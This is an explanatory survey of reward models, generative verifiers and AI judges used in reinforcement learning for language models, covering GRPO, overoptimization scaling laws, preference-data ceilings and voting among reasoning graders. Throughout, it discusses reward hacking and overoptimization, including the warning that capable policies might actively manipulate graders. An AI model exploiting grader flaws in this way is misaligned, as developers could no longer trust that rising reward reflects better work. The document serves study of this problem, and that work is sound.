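# Scaling reward models, generative verifiers and AI judges in reinforcement learning

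## How does a model's grade become a reward in training?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of on examples to imitate. The model being trained, called the policy, produces an output. A grader, which can be a program or a model, gives that output a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning late in training, once a model can already write fluent text, to improve how it solves problems, follows instructions or holds a conversation.

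A chess program gets its reward from the rules of chess. Some language tasks, such as sums, also have one right answer, but others, such as essay plans, do not, and many useful tasks fall in between. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) compares the two main approaches. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model trained on people's preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a check replaces that model. In the simplest case, it gives 1 if the answer matches the known correct one and 0 otherwise. In both approaches, the learning algorithm receives only the numbers, so a wrong grade affects training just as strongly as a correct one.

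### One training step

A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and still used for the specialist models behind *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A step starts from a batch of questions. For each question the policy samples a group of answers, with enough randomness that they differ: 64 per question in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on its R1 reasoning model. The grader scores every answer. The algorithm then converts each reward r(i) into an advantage A(i), a measure of how the answer compares with the rest of its group:

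A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer receives that same advantage. The update makes those tokens more probable in that context if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The algorithm also limits how much a single update can improve the training objective by changing a token's probability, so that one lucky batch does not change the policy too much. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it does not need this network.

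Suppose the policy answers one question eight times and gets it right twice. A perfect grader gives two rewards of 1 and six of 0. The table shows the advantages in that case and in two cases where the grader makes one mistake.

| Grader's behaviour | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the two correct answers only | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
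| Also accepts one wrong answer | 0.375 | 0.48 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Rejects one of the two correct answers | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

The second row shows a false positive, a wrong answer that the grader accepts. Its advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, so training reinforces it as strongly as each correct answer. The two correct answers lose about a quarter of their advantage, and the wrong answer receives a third of the total positive advantage on this question. The last row shows a false negative, a correct answer that the grader rejects. Its advantage falls from +1.73 to −0.38, so training makes a good answer less likely, while the one correct answer that the grader accepts gets too large a boost.

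The exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is computed, which *OR Else* (2026) notes varies between implementations. Dividing by seven instead of eight in that calculation changes the first row to +1.62 and −0.54. Whether to divide by the standard deviation at all is also disputed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that the division gives extra weight to questions on which the answers vary little in correctness, which is why the lone accepted answer in the last row scores so high. Skipping the division removes this bias but weakens the signal from hard questions that the policy solves only occasionally.

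If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A grader that is too generous by the same amount to every answer in a group therefore does no direct harm, but it does need to rank and separate those answers correctly.

### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader is a set of fixed rules. For math problems, *DeepSeek-R1* describes requiring the final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a program can compare it with the known result. For programming contest problems, a compiler runs the code against test cases. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking (earning reward through a flaw in the grader) in large training runs.

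Rule-based checkers are hard to sway with persuasive text, but they can misjudge a correct answer because of its notation. A matrix or piecewise function, for example, can be written correctly in many ways. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) collected 168 cases in which math-verify, a widely used rule-based checker, and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference. The o3 model agreed with human labels in 94.05% of them. Because the sample contains only disagreements, this figure shows which checker handled difficult notation better, but not either checker's overall error rate.

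A second kind of grader, the model-based verifier, receives the question, the policy's answer and a reference answer, and checks whether the two answers agree. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using such a verifier for questions whose correct answer is free-form text, and rules wherever they suffice.

Where no reference exists, developers have long relied on the scalar reward model, a language model with an extra output layer (a "head") that returns one number and writes no text. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one. The Bradley–Terry formula, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets it out, links the scores to the labels:

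P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scored answer's probability to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities, and a score of 3 means little by itself. GRPO suits such a grader well because it subtracts the group's mean score, which removes any constant added to all the scores.

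The preferences can come from a model instead of people. For R1's helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek used its earlier model V3 to compare each pair of answers four times, shuffling their order to cancel any bias towards either position. It kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear enough difference.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. In the version *DeepSeekMath* tested, the algorithm normalises the step scores across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. For example, if a three-step solution has an error in the last step and normalised scores of +1, +1 and −1.5, the tokens in the three steps receive advantages of +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The faulty step gets the largest penalty, but the correct second step is also penalised because its sum includes the last step's score. A single grade for the final answer would have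 penalised all three steps equally.

A judge is a language model that scores or compares answers by generating text, and a rubric is a written list of criteria for it to apply. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a judge with a rubric to train a policy that writes research reports. The judge marks each criterion from 0 to 4, and the program rescales the marks to between 0 and 1 and takes their weighted average as the main reward. A report with marks of 4, 2 and 0 on criteria weighted 3, 2 and 1 would earn (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 6, or about 0.67. The program then adds smaller rewards for format, citation quality and tool use.

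Reasoning graders write out an analysis before they give a verdict. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained such judges to give each answer a whole-number score from 0 to 9. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, so a judge that put 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 would yield a reward of 7.4. These finer scores reduce ties within a group of answers, and tied scores don't show which answer is better. Not every model is a good starting point. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a failed attempt to train an ordinary 70-billion-parameter chat model to write a critique before grading, and success after switching to a 49-billion-parameter model built for reasoning.

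The categories overlap, since a verifier with a reference answer and a judge with a rubric can both reason at length. Developers have also moved between them. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek still uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, but for the rest it has replaced scalar reward models with a grader that generates text, with rubrics guiding the training data. The policy network itself acts as the grader. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 as well, and adds that developers often document these practices only in part.

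### Measuring whether the answers improved

A rising reward shows that the grader is giving the policy's answers higher scores. Checking whether the answers are better requires a separate measure of quality, and collecting human judgements at every stage of training costs too much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) simulated those judgements with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold grader. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy graders of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs. They rewarded the policy using only a proxy's scores and tracked the quality of its answers using the gold grader's scores.

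Liu and colleagues adopted this design, with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold grader and judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as proxies. The design makes careful comparison practical, but the gold grader is itself a model, so a policy could in principle produce answers that it, too, wrongly grades highly.

These experiments need a measure of how far training has moved the policy, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For answers y that the trained policy gives to a prompt x,

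KL = average of log(probability of y under the trained policy / probability of y under the starting policy)

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they are identical. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms, and 2 nats means roughly that the trained policy's typical answers are seven times as probable as they were at the start. Many training recipes subtract a small multiple of the KL divergence from the objective to keep the policy close to a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001, while Liu and colleagues left the term out by default because they saw no benefit from it.

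*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) sets a limit K on the divergence, and the policy maximises the proxy's score within that limit. Overoptimization then means that, beyond some value of K, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls.

A grader can also improve answers without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy produces N answers and the grader keeps the one it scores highest. This selection changes the distribution of answers, and Gao and colleagues calculate the KL divergence from the original policy as log N − (N − 1)/N. That comes to 1.2 nats for 8 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000, so each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimisation, so they advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

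### What can be scaled, and the limits of a test score

Developers can scale up a grader by giving it more parameters, training it on more preference pairs or graded answers, or letting it do more computation each time it grades. The last option, inference compute, is mostly open to graders that generate text, because a reasoning grader can generate more reasoning before it grades, whereas a scalar reward model makes only one pass over the answer. This extra computation can require a lot of hardware. Liu and colleagues trained their policy on four machines with eight graphics processors each and needed another four such machines just to host the reasoning judge.

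The obvious way to check a grader is to measure its static accuracy, which is its agreement with reference labels on a fixed test set. Liu and colleagues measured this on 738 examples from the same collection as the judges' training data. Such a test shows how the grader handles answers like those it was trained on, but each training update changes the policy, which soon produces different kinds of answers. *DeepSeekMath* warns that an old reward model may no longer be good enough as training proceeds, and Aggarwal and colleagues make the same point about language models used as graders without special training.

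Apart from drift, another problem is that training selects for high scores, whether they come from quality or from grading errors. Consider a grader that accepts every correct answer and wrongly accepts just 1% of incorrect ones. On a hard question that the policy gets right 1% of the time, about half of the accepted answers are wrong, although the grader's accuracy on that question is 99%. If the wrong ones share a feature that the grader overrates, such as a phrase or a layout, each update makes that feature more frequent, and an error too rare to notice in the test set can affect a large share of the answers graded during training. For R1, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on them risked reward hacking.

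## What do a larger reward model and more preference data buy?

A reward model with fewer errors gives the policy fewer to exploit, and developers can try to build one by adding parameters or collecting more comparisons. Gao and colleagues made the first extensive measurements of how much each helps when a policy is optimised against the reward model. All their models came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The gold grader always preferred the answer it scored higher, so the proxies' training labels contained no noise, and their errors came from limited size and limited data. To study size, they kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons, and changed only the proxy.

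### How the gold score rises and falls

As optimisation went on, the gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score over the starting policy, two formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how steeply the curve rises, and β sets how strongly it bends back down. The curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at log d = α/β − 1. Substituting these distances into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

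| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain in gold score at the peak | α²/4β | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain has gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

Best-of-N sampling therefore loses its entire gain at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times.

The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples, and it then accurately predicted the gold score for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it probably fails near the start of training. The researchers kept it because the alternatives extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's score, the only score a developer sees during ordinary training.

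For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and β fell as the proxy grew. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every proxy size, and only β fell. A larger reward model mainly postponed the decline in gold score, which can substantially raise the best achievable gain. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at 7.4 nats with a gain of 1.36. If a larger proxy lowers β by 20%, to 0.4, the peak moves to 20 nats and the gain rises by about a third, to 1.79.

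Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to two sorts of error. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with a third of the gold score's variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings 0.75 points of gold score on average, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. For the gold score to fall, errors must grow as answers move away from the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. The researchers attribute most of β to this second sort of error, so they interpret the smaller β of larger proxies as a sign of greater robustness. They did not measure the two sorts of error separately.

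Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score that the policy reached at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so it was no substitute for a better proxy. Its effect resembled stopping training early. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Their formula suggests a benefit from replacing the reward model during training. If k fresh reward models each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the total gain is d(α − β log d + β log k), which exceeds the gain from a single model by βd log k. They did not test this calculation experimentally.

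### Larger policies, and policies that grade themselves

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not exploit a reward model's flaws sooner than a smaller one. They trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy reward model, then repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

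This is reassuring, but two sizes are limited evidence for a trend, and both policies were weak by current standards. The researchers thought these models could not actively manipulate a grader, and warned that the fitted laws may break down for models that can.

In direct alignment methods, the policy and the reward model are the same network. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs. The implied reward for an answer is a constant times log(its current probability / its probability before training). Training raises this reward for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A smaller constant lets the policy move further from its starting point.

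Direct alignment algorithms such as DPO have no separate grader to exploit, yet Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They used the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to those in the dataset in place of the gold score. This win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the constant that limits the divergence was set loosely, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

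Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-N, fit about as well. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls, but they don't determine the exact form of the curve.

In these experiments, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and began to decline almost at once, while the largest declined less and, under IPO, hardly at all. In direct alignment a larger policy is also a larger reward model, so Rafailov and colleagues may have seen the same benefit that Gao and colleagues got from larger proxies. That could explain why the result seems to contradict Gao's finding about policy size. The smaller models' implied rewards also followed answer length more closely, which suggests that they relied more on simple features.

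Part of the problem is that a preference dataset covers a tiny share of the possible answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with A and B equally likely at the start, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A policy can reach that loss by splitting all its probability evenly between A and B, but also by putting nearly all of it on C, which isn't in the data, and splitting the rest evenly between them.

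### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger models did not need much less data to pass this threshold, although the researchers mention that other internal results contradicted this. Beyond the threshold, every model improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

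New comparisons lowered validation loss far more than repeated passes over old ones. A reward model that guesses at random has a validation loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered this to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, whereas one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. There was also weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss. But α and β followed a less clear trend with data than with size, and Gao and colleagues gave no formula for the effect of data on them.

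In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one. They start from a simplified model. Each possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of all answers suitable. The developer has M comparisons between pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and a KL budget of K nats. However the developer uses the comparisons, the average gain over the starting policy obeys

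gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof derives one bound on the gain from the budget and another from the data, and the smaller one applies. Before optimisation, the policy picks answers without any information about their rewards, so its expected reward is just the average. A standard inequality from information theory shows that a change of K nats can raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. Setting t = √(2K)/σ minimises this bound to σ√(2K).

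M preference comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others. So the policy can do no better than choose the best of the compared answers that suit the prompt. On average, at most 2pM answers do, and the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the policy falling back on an average answer.

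Suppose every answer suits every prompt, so p = 1, and the KL budget is too large to matter. With 1,000 comparisons, log(2,001) is 7.6 and the ceiling is about 3.9σ. With 1,000,000 comparisons, log(2,000,001) is 14.5 and the ceiling is about 5.4σ, so a thousand times as much data raises the ceiling by 38%. Doubling the data adds 0.17σ at 1,000 comparisons and 0.13σ at 1,000,000.

The policy must also move further from its starting point to get the full benefit. The formula suggests increasing K in step with log(pM), because a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization with no added benefit. Best-of-N sampling would need about 5,400 samples per prompt to reach a K of 7.6 nats, and about 5.4 million to reach 14.5.

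Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come within a factor of √2 of the ceiling when both the data and the KL budget are large. The developer picks about √(2M) answers and compares every pair among them to obtain a complete ranking.

The theory has no term for the size of the reward model. It also treats answers outside the comparisons as unknown, whereas a real reward model starts from a pretrained language model and can judge answers unlike any it has compared. The fraction p only roughly represents this ability to generalise. The formula gives an upper limit on what the best use of the data could achieve, so it produces a plateau and cannot predict how far the gold score will fall afterwards with an actual proxy.

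The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold grader and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from a public chat dataset and built 300 pairs of answers for each, for a maximum of 300,000 comparisons. They then scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, recorded the highest gold gain from each proxy, and fitted these gains with a + b√(log M).

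For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-N sampling, the proposed √(log M) curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from the proposed curve. The two are similar because √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and is nearly a straight line in log M over that range. For the two larger proxies, the tests on noiseless labels favoured √(log M) over log M.

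With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, the fits for the two smaller proxies explained about 95 to 96% of the variation, and log M fit the smallest proxy slightly better than the square root did. The evidence for strongly diminishing returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for the square root. The researchers enlarged the dataset by increasing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, so the curve combines the effects of more labels and wider coverage. They tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates reinforcement learning, but did not train a policy.

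### Larger models and more data on fixed tests

Most studies of larger reward models measure static accuracy, which is much cheaper than optimising against each one. An early fit comes from Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, approximated accuracy on their helpfulness data, for P parameters and D comparisons, as

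accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

With natural logarithms, ten times as many parameters adds 1.6 percentage points of accuracy, and ten times as much data adds 3.5. Accuracy followed no such rule on a second dataset, which consisted of summaries. It changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion, and the researchers wondered whether this was because a 6-billion-parameter model had written the summaries.

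*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) later used far more data and found that the trend depends on what the test measures. It turned votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange into 15 million preference pairs and trained reward models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on them. On tests where the rejected answers read well but had factual errors or strayed off topic, every model's loss fell as a power law with more data. On tests of mathematics, code and knowledge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none, the 7-billion one improved on some and got worse on others, and only the 72-billion one improved on all.

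On subjective preferences, such as people's votes between chatbots, more data did not help at any model size, and the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion one. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to style. Early in training, their models agreed with 82% of votes for the longer answer but only 57% of votes for the shorter one. With more training, agreement with votes for the shorter answer rose, while agreement with votes for the longer one stayed about the same. The models therefore relied less on length, but many of the test votes still favoured longer answers. After a statistical correction for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model mostly beat the 7-billion one. More data still did not help after the correction, and the researchers do not explain why.

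The measured benefit of more preference data depends on the benchmark. The 72-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 256 answers to each question in two chat benchmarks, both graded by an AI judge. On Arena Hard, whose judge is told to value concise answers, results improved until about 10 million training pairs. On Alpaca Eval, which has no such instruction, they were best at 0.6 million.

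The source of the comparisons can matter as much as their number. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. On RewardBench, a standard test, it scored 84.4% with pairs from StackExchange, 77.0% with Reddit and 69.0% with Quora. Pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3%.

Training on the forum data first also improved results from later training on smaller, more carefully labelled sets. For the 72-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy on a code test from 60.8% to 69.3% when the labelled set had about 7,000 pairs, but only from 72.2% to 73.5% when it had 800,000. Without the forum data, the model scored lower on a harmlessness test after training on the 800,000-pair set (60.5%) than on the 7,000-pair set (69.4%). The two sets differ in content as well as size, so the comparison does not isolate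 the effect of quantity.

The Chinese company Skywork AI tried to improve the quality and quantity of preference data together. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with pairs that human annotators had checked. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-labelled ones as examples. In each round, the team looked for pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs. They then extended the collection with automatic filtering and trained the final reward models on 26 million pairs. The table shows scores in percent for four of these models and for INF-ORM, the best earlier open model in the study.

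| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, 0.6 billion | 85.2 | 61.3 | 74.4 | 67.6 | 70.9 |
| Skywork V2, 1.7 billion | 90.3 | 68.3 | 78.7 | 72.9 | 75.2 |
| Skywork V2, 4 billion | 93.4 | 75.5 | 81.6 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| Skywork V2, 8 billion | 93.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 73.8 |

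The average score rises with every increase in model size, but the gain per doubling shrinks from about 2.9 points to 2.1 and then 1.5. Scores on JudgeBench do not rise steadily. The 1.7-billion-parameter model beats INF-ORM on average with a fortieth of the parameters, although it loses on both versions of RewardBench. Skywork's previous 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 69.1%, so the new data and a newer base model together raised the average more than scaling from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters did.

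A reward model can improve on one test without improving on others. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to over 90% brought no consistent improvement on seven newer tests. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

Preference labels are scarce, but reward models can first be trained on a task that needs none. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) sampled answers from many language models and trained reward models, called POLAR, to recognise when two answers came from the same model. They then trained the reward models on human rankings in a shorter stage. The trained models compare the policy's answer with a reference answer and return a single number.

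In five pretraining runs with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, the validation loss followed a power law, 0.9 × N^(−0.0425) for N parameters, so making the model ten times larger lowers the loss by about 9%. This loss measures how well the model recognises a common source, and lowering it does not guarantee better agreement with people. The finished models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters did about equally well on tests of human preference.

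The two POLAR models differed more as graders in reinforcement learning. Dou and colleagues used each to train four policies and averaged the results over 20 benchmarks. All four policies scored higher when trained with the larger model, by 3.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.9 for Qwen2.5 32B and about 0.6 for the other two. Conventional reward models gained less from size in the same experiments. Moving from Skywork's earlier 8-billion-parameter model to its 27-billion one added 0.2 to 0.8 points. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that size can also help judges that generate text, using models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

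## Are graders more accurate when they reason before scoring?

A grader that generates text can use extra inference compute to write a longer analysis before its verdict, or to write several analyses of the same answer and combine the verdicts, which researchers call voting. Most of the evidence that either method helps comes from tests on fixed sets of labelled answers. These tests measure static accuracy, but not whether a more accurate grader also trains a better policy.

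### Learning to write a check

The approach took its current form when Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained language models to grade mathematics by predicting text. Their simplest verifier reads a question and a solution, then answers "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". The probability it gives to "Yes" is the score. A second version first writes a rationale that checks the solution line by line. Because each sampled rationale can differ, the researchers drew K of them, normally 32, and averaged:

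score = (1/K) × sum over the K rationales of P("Yes" given the question, the solution and that rationale)

This verifier learns from rationales. Generating them with a model and keeping those with the right verdict works poorly, because a model that checks carelessly can still guess the right verdict half the time. The researchers therefore gave Gemini 1.0 Pro, which wrote the rationales, a reference solution to compare against. They left the reference out of the verifier's training inputs, so the verifier learned to check solutions without one.

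One test problem concerns two streaming services that cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for taking both. A wrong solution treated $10 as the price of both services together and got $8 instead of $16. A verifier trained as a plain classifier scored this solution 0.999. The reasoning verifier recalculated the price and scored it 0.0015.

A 9-billion-parameter verifier that reasons before scoring was more accurate than a classifier at choosing among 32 solutions to college mathematics problems, which neither had trained on. Its choices were correct 56.1% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the classifier. On elementary mathematics the gap was only half a point. A version that answered "Yes" or "No" without a rationale did about as well as the classifier or slightly better, so most of the gain came from writing out the check. Training also mattered, since Gemini 1.0 Pro, prompted to judge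 with the same number of votes, did worse than the smaller trained verifiers. When the reasoning verifier picked the best of several attempts by Gemini 1.0 Pro at a set of grade-school problems, accuracy rose from 73% on the first attempt to 93.4%, though much of that rise comes from having several attempts to choose from.

### Training a grader by reinforcement learning

These verifiers learned by imitating written rationales. In 2025 several groups instead trained graders by reinforcement learning. The grader is the policy. It writes an analysis and a verdict, and a simple rule rewards it when the verdict matches a known label.

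*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepSeek's version, DeepSeek-GRM, which is built on Google's Gemma-2-27B. Given a question and one or more answers, the model first writes principles, which are criteria suited to that question. It then critiques each answer against them and scores each with a whole number from 1 to 10.

A preliminary experiment had shown that the principles needed training, because good ones improved accuracy but models did not reliably produce them. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with principles it wrote itself. When the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct grades, it scored 77.8%. An untrained Gemma model scored 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0% under the same three conditions.

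Training had two stages. In the first, the researchers sampled three critiques per question, threw out those with wrong verdicts, and dropped questions that the model got right every time. They also sampled some critiques after telling the model which answer was best, although this sometimes led it to skip the reasoning. They trained the grader on the remaining critiques, mixed with ordinary instruction data. In the second stage, they trained it using GRPO, with a reward of +1 when it gave the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. Training was most stable with a KL coefficient of 0.08, twice the one in *DeepSeekMath*. When the coefficient was too small, the grader tended to collapse on some kinds of question.

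At grading time, DeepSeek-GRM samples many sets of principles and critiques in parallel, shuffling the order of the answers each time, and adds up the scores. A scalar "meta" reward model filters the samples. It is trained to predict whether a critique reached the right verdict, and by default only the half it rates highest count towards the total.

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges without human preference labels. The judges, built at Meta from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, were rewarded for picking the better of two answers. For 17,000 chat prompts, the worse answer came from a model that distorted the instruction and answered the distorted version. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer was an incorrect one.

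A third design, *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), reasons differently depending on the task. If the question needs calculation, code or specialist knowledge, the grader solves it first and compares both answers with its own solution. For chat, it writes a weighted rubric and applies it. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone did not bring out the full reasoning ability of an ordinary chat model, so they first trained it on 8,700 examples of reasoning written by stronger models such as OpenAI's o3.

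Developers of large models also use reasoning verifiers in production training. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, cite the reports on Kimi k1.5 and Seed1.5-Thinking as examples. The method has also spread to images, but *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) describes it as little explored for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps.

### What voting can and cannot correct

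Suppose five graders each misjudge 20% of answers, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least three of them are wrong:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

Voting cuts the error rate from 20% to about 6%, and eleven such graders would bring it to about 1.2%.

Now suppose the five graders share half of their errors. On 10% of answers they all make the same mistake, and on the rest each errs independently one time in nine. Each grader still has an error rate of 20%, but the majority vote is wrong on about 11% of answers, and adding more graders can't reduce that below 10%. If they share every error, the majority vote is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single grader.

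Repeated samples from one model come from the same parameters and training data, so they are likely to share many errors. On PPE Correctness, a test with checkable answers, taking 32 votes raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter J1 judge only from 72.9% to 73.7%, and that of the 8-billion one from 59.2% to 61.9%. If the larger judge's errors had been independent, 31 votes would have left well under 1% of its verdicts wrong. Instead 26.3% were wrong, so almost all of its mistakes recurred from sample to sample.

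DeepSeek-GRM gained more from voting. The table gives its average accuracy in percent over four sets of preference tests.

| Samples per grade | Adding up all scores | Adding up the half that the filter rates highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

The first eight samples bring most of the benefit, and the next 24 add only 0.4 points without the filter. The gains also look larger because they are measured against a single randomly sampled grade. The same grader scored 69.9% when it always chose the most probable next token, which takes no more compute than one random sample. Compared with that score, 32 votes add 1.1 points without the filter and 2.9 with it.

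Part of the gain from adding up scores may come from finer grading. A single whole-number score from 1 to 10 often produces ties, whereas the sum of 32 such scores can take 289 values. The principles also contribute, since accuracy with eight votes fell from 70.6% to 68.0% without them.

Unlike a vote, the filter can select a minority of good critiques over a majority of bad ones. On PPE Correctness, adding up all 32 scores gave 60.4% accuracy, using only the 16 best-rated samples gave 63.2%, and using only the single best-rated one gave 65.2%. For questions of this kind, the improvement seems to come largely from the scalar model that rates the critiques.

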